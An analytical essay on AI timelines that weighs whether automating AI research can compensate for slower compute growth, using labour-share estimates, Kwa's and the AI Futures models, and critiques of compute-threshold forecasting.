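The extra labour needed to double the pace of research depends on labour's share of research, s, which measures how much labour matters relative to compute for experiments. If compute stays the same, multiplying labour by m multiplies research output by m^s. The last column below uses the lowest multiplier in Davidson's model, which is 1/(1 − f) when a fraction f of tasks is automated.

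| Labour's share of research | Source of the share | Labour needed to double the pace | Tasks to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's appendix | 2.8 times as much | 64% |
| 0.5 | Cotra | 4 times | 75% |
| 0.35 | Top of Kwa's range | 7 times | 86% |
| 0.12 | Bottom of Kwa's range | 320 times | 99.7% |

If the first row is right, AI could offset a severe hardware slowdown well before it automates all research. Under the last row's estimate, AI would have to automate nearly all research first, so this feedback would come too late to affect the forecast. The estimates differ so much that the choice of share matters more than the details of any model built on it.

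Faster coding increases research labour by less than it increases the amount of code. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) treats research as a combination of code and everything else. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight, their output rises by a factof the square root of eight, or about 2.8. That would just about double the pace in the first row, but speed up research by only 13% at the bottom of Kwa's range.

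A faster pace would also be hard to sustain. If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, research output would have to grow about fourfold a year to keep algorithms improving ninefold a year. A one-off doubling of the pace would fade within a few years unless AI kept taking over more of the work.

Arguments for a lasting acceleration mostly concern what happens after full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that hardware stays constant. Better software then lets a company run more and better automated researchers, but each further improvement takes more research. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and progress speeds up.

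Forethought acknowledges that a fixed supply of chips limits experiments and that training each new generation of models could take months, but argues that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute and finish sooner. This is plausible, but the comparison counts researchers and leaves out the growth in their compute over the same period, which may have produced much of the progress.

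Before full automation, the feedback is weaker because people still limit the pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that even partial automation can shorten the path to full automation in Davidson's model. It adds that the model's output depends mostly on the rate and ceiling of automation, which are highly uncertain.

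### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, includes both a compute slowdown and feedback from automation. In the symbols used here, it says

A′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (H/(C × A))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research, and v sets how quickly f rises with effective compute.

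The two equations form a feedback loop. Better algorithms raise C × A, which raises f. People then concentrate on the tasks that aren't yet automated, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in January 2026 | 5× a year |
| Tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
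| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double each year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× in 2030, falling steadily to 1.25× by 2058 |

The range for 1/v implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Combined with the starting share, this range implies that 99% automation requires effective compute 3 to 10 orders of magnitude above that of the January 2026 models, with a midpoint of 6.3.

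The median simulation reaches 99% automation in mid- to late 2032. At the growth rates of January 2026, effective compute would rise 13-fold a year and cover 6.3 OOMs by about September 2031. This rough check suggests that the slowdown and diminishing returns add only about a year, net of the speedup from automation. Even at 99% automation, when labour has risen a hundredfold, the middle of the ranges implies that research goes only about 2.6 times as fast as it would without AI.

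The date depends most on β and 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 moves it to 2034, and 1/v alone would have to exceed 3.6 to push it past 2036. Labour's share has little effect because research labour and compute both grow quickly in the model. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

This claim is too strong. The slowdown Kwa models is mild, with compute still growing about 1.9-fold a year in 2035. Kwa also considers progress to have hit a wall if growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and researchers find no breakthroughs or new ways to use their resources. People who expect a slowdown worry about a similar case. The model's inputs are educated guesses, as Kwa says, and AI did too little research before 2025 for anyone to test the model on past data.

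### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, while Kwa's has eight. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. It then matches the best human's research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers.

Kwa treats coding and research taste as a single skill and assumes some tasks always remain for people. The AI Futures Model lets AI automate coding completely. It also lets abundant work on one task make up slightly for a shortage on another, and it limits how far labour can replace compute. Its original version set the requirement for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time horizon trend. Kwa criticises this because one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier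 than the last, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The August 2026 version adds two other ways to set the requirement. The AI Futures Project prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, expected an Automated Coder when it reached about 20, and thought the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full model adjusts this estimate for changes in compute, staff and automation.

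The group's revisions show how much partial automation matters to such forecasts. In December 2025, its new model put a coding milestone five years later than its previous model had. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The previous model had not accounted for diminishing returns and contained an error that made early speedups too large.

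In runs of the AI Futures Model, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on when it starts. With inputs that have the Automated Coder arriving in 2030, freezing compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039. Freezing growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, about a year later than without the freeze, because developers had already had two more years of compute growth. Since even this shorter delay moved the milestone past 2030, a sharp slowdown as late as 2029 could still lower the probability of reaching it by the end of 2030.

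A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the model to examine a harsher case, in which a company keeps only a tenth of its research and training compute and never gets more. In the median simulation, progress was about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Progress slowed tenfold at first because new training added only a tenth as much to the best model. It then partly recovered as better algorithms made each FLOP more valuable.

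How far progress recovers depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If they never got harder to find, progress would end up slowing only as much as research effort fell, perhaps 2.5-fold. If they were almost impossible to find, the slowdown would remain tenfold.

Even full automation might not overcome a lack of compute. Simulations with Lifland's December 2025 inputs were a test of whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating without more compute. In the median case it could not, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

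### Telling the two mechanisms apart

The clearest evidence of whether AI labour can make up for scarcer compute would be the rate of algorithmic progress at a company whose compute growth has slowed. If progress is limited by compute for experiments, it should weaken over the following months or years, roughly in proportion to the compute available for research. If AI labour can compensate, progress should hold up or accelerate as AI takes over more tasks. Training compute alone is the wrong measure of the slowdown, because a company can shrink its largest training run while giving its researchers far more chips.

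Anthropic's recent acceleration is an early, imperfect test of the proportional model. If the company was already quadrupling its research compute each year, then under that model, improving its AI models twice as fast would require sixteenfold annual growth. Anthropic's spending has risen about fourfold a year, which suggests that something else helped, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that research compute explains much of it. A yearly breakdown of Anthropic's compute between experiments, training and customers would do much to settle the disagreement.

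Measurements of how much AI helps individual developers are less useful than they look. METR (2026) found in February that its study was missing many of the developers and tasks that gain the most from AI. Developers increasingly refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, so the measured speedups were probably too low. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether extra labour produces better algorithms or just more experiments waiting for chips.

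A better sign would be how fast algorithms improve as compute per worker falls. In Kwa's faster simulations, human and AI coders together have much less compute per worker in 2030 than in early 2026. In the slower ones, where 99% automation comes around 2035, compute per worker stays about the same. If companies add many AI researchers but few chips, and their algorithms keep improving faster, feedback is strong enough to matter. If the extra researchers make little difference, the yearly odds will fall as compute growth slows.

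## Whether reaching the compute figure would mean automated research

A reachable probability is only the chance that developers will have enough compute. To forecast automated research, we multiply it by the probability that enough compute would produce an AI that does the research. If 60% of the requirement distribution is within reach by 2030 and the second probability is 70%, the forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

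The premise combines four claims:

- Effective compute, a single number, summarises how capable a model is.
- Current methods can produce an AI researcher at some scale.
- Once developers can afford the training run, one of them will carry it out.
- The developer can put the trained model to work soon afterwards.

A forecaster who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the claims above it are true, would give the premise about a 66% chance and the forecast a 39% chance.

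### One number for capability

Compute predicts ability best among the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to training compute. These models were the top scorers in the earliest and latest parts of the study's data, respectively. They find that growth in compute alone can account for all of the improvement between the two.

Compute is a much poorer guide to how an individual model will score. It explains only 32% of the differences in scores across all 809 models in the study. Another 32% to 47%, depending on the sample, comes from features specific to each model, such as its fine-tuning. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI, which he believes thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5,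 a stronger model, with less compute. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Effective compute can account for these cases by crediting GPT-5 with better algorithms, but only after its results are known. This weakens it as a forecasting tool, though it may not change the probability much. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is about 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude. Adding that variation to a requirement distribution with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude raises the standard deviation only to 4.05.

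Uneven skills are a bigger problem. The 41-fold difference becomes 186-fold on a test of difficult maths, so a model's effective compute depends on the task. Research may rely most on the skills that improve slowest. Redwood Research finds that AI has quite bad taste and judgement in many fields, and that these are improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent, possibly because taste comes mostly from pre-training, which may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

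If algorithmic progress of all kinds continues at 10× a year, effective compute grows by 6.3 OOMs between late 2026 and late 2030. That is 3 OOMs more than the 3.3 OOMs between mid-2026 models and full automation on Davidson's curve. But if taste improves only a half to a third as fast, its gain is equivalent to 2.1 to 3.2 OOMs, which is 0.1 to 1.2 OOMs too few. The middle case is less affected because its 3× rate already covers only pre-training.

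### Whether current methods are enough

Current methods have so far kept working at larger scales. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, there had been no paradigm shift by 2026. The essay identifies only two breaks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models started computing for longer on each question. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that models with GPT-3's design would not become much more capable than GPT-3. Later models are much more capable, although developers also changed how they train them.

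An objection from 2025 is that developers lack the data to train AI for long projects. A researcher working for months has to keep track of old code, failed experiments, error reports and colleagues' comments, which could easily exceed a million tokens. Most training documents are only a few thousand tokens long. They also tend to contain finished work, without the attempts and feedback that led to it. A model trained only on finished papers might learn that a literature review comes before an experiment, but not how to use the results of one experiment to choose the next.

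On this view, models can't write the missing records because they can't yet do the work. Developers would have to pay people to record long projects, which might delay automation by a few years to several decades.

The performance of models in 2026 is good evidence against part of this objection. Redwood Research describes giving AI agents two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of initial guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They could do this because the results were easy to check. An agent can write tests, see what fails and try again, so it can recover from mistakes without having been trained on records of similar projects.

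The same setup did worse on AI research. On one task, improving something that people had already optimised well, it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. Most AI research either requires expensive experiments to check or depends on judgement.

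Experiments that need a lot of compute also make training harder. A model learns by trial and error over many attempts, and developers can't give it a large computing cluster for each one. They might instead train it on experiments that need less compute, and Redwood Research thinks the skill might transfer to larger ones without much difficulty. The data objection is therefore much stronger for learning to use scarce compute well than for long tasks in general.

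Measurements of long tasks are also less reliable than they seem. As of a January update to its time-horizon tests, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### From affordable to achieved

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, which may be before anyone trains one. She told Filan (2021) that developers might have the compute and know how to use it but still lack the necessary data or training environments.

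The best reason to expect a company to do a training run it can afford is that several rich companies are competing, and an AI that automated research would be worth far more than it cost to train. But nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a large run.

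Competition can even discourage the largest runs. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, by You's estimate, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. The run would have occupied around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed its GPUs for customers and experiments. Transformer adds that OpenAI was under intense pressure to release a better model soon. It could do so by summer 2025 with more reasoning training, but not with a much larger pre-training run.

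The wait for a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP was short. GPT-6 Astra's run probably passed that figure in 2026, though the estimate may include more than pre-training. The hardware cases for 2030 also project the runs developers are likely to carry out, not the largest they could afford, so they already allow for most of the gap between the two. Any further discount should cover only what those cases leave out, such as a government stopping the run or a developer using the compute on the wrong kind of model.

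### From trained to working

In his 2023 forecast of transformative AI, Barnett allowed three to nine months for pre-training, then six to twelve months for fine-tuning and safety evaluation. He expected deployment to take another one to three years, even without regulation, while companies added hardware and workers adjusted.

Most of the deployment delay doesn't apply to automated research, which can begin inside one company whose staff would be used to working with AI. Suppose an automated researcher uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed work, Cotra's estimate for a transformative model. At 30% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 100,000 automated researchers. OpenAI couldn't give all its chips to this, but a tenth of them would support 10,000. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI from accelerating Anthropic's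 research further over the next year, although much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

If fine-tuning and evaluation take six to twelve months, a model must finish pre-training between late 2029 and mid-2030 to be in use by the end of 2030. A company might shorten the wait by using an unfinished version internally, but it would be relying on a model it hadn't fully tested.

Regulation could add further delay. Barnett thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing substantial delayed it, but his median was about 20 years away once he allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in his model. Research inside a few companies is more likely to avoid regulatory delays, because a rule about releasing AI to the public might not apply to it.

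### Critics of compute thresholds

Some critics reject forecasting AGI from the brain's compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that even a careful estimate of the brain's FLOP gives no useful forecast, because brains and computers use computation too differently. He draws an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers also use energy very differently.

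Yudkowsky agrees that AGI becomes possible when the falling hardware requirement meets the growing supply. But he argues that forecasters can't predict how the requirement will fall, because they would need to know how human knowledge of AI will grow and how much hardware AGI would take at each level of knowledge. He says that estimating the brain's computation instead is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

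This is a strong argument against using a brain's computation as a central estimate. It is a weaker argument against a requirement based on AI models, because researchers can observe how those models improve with compute. But the last tasks in research may depend on knowledge nobody has yet, and researchers can't infer from past models how much hardware those tasks will need.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises a different criticism from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing power grows for long enough, even an absurdly wasteful method such as simulating evolution eventually becomes possible. The essay replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when that happens, given its assumptions. But it agrees with Nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on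 one or two rough guesses, as Cotra's did on the rate of algorithmic progress.

Defenders reply that a rough measure still sets a soft upper bound on the date, even if the first successful design looks nothing like the one in the calculation. That bound holds only if scaling current methods would eventually produce an AI researcher.

### Delay or another route

Missing data, a postponed training run or a longer evaluation than expected would delay automated research, so it is better to shift the forecast in time than to multiply it by a fixed discount. With a median requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP and a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, the probability that the required compute is reachable by late 2030 is 58% in the middle case. If a model needs another year after its training run before it can do research, only runs finished by late 2029 count, and the probability falls to 48%.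 A two-year delay lowers it to 37%. The 58% probability would then apply to late 2031 with a one-year delay, or late 2032 with a two-year delay.

If current methods can't automate AI research with any amount of compute, someone will have to find another method. The compute forecast is little help in predicting when that will happen.

Another route could also succeed first. Cotra told Filan that many specialised models, perhaps combined with hand-written programs, might transform the world before anyone could train a single model to do it. In the opening example, the main route fails by 2030 in 58% of cases. If another route succeeds in a tenth of those, the forecast rises by about 6 percentage points, to 48%. It would have to succeed in nearly a third of them to bring the forecast back to 60%.

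The four years to 2030 seem too short to find a new method and build what it needs, although AI's growing role in research makes this less certain. Epoch AI's guide reports that Cotra thinks her model overestimates the probability for near dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and underestimates it for distant ones, because researchers will probably have found other paths by then.

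The discount shouldn't include doubts that the requirement distribution already covers. Suppose the forecaster's distribution gives a 10% chance that no amount of compute in the range is enough, as Cotra's did, and that this doubt also helped lower the premise's probability to 0.7. Removing the duplicate raises that probability to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and the forecast from 42% to 47%. The discount should also be smaller when the requirement is based on what AI already automates rather than on brains, because current methods have already produced models that do some of the work, and companies use them for it.
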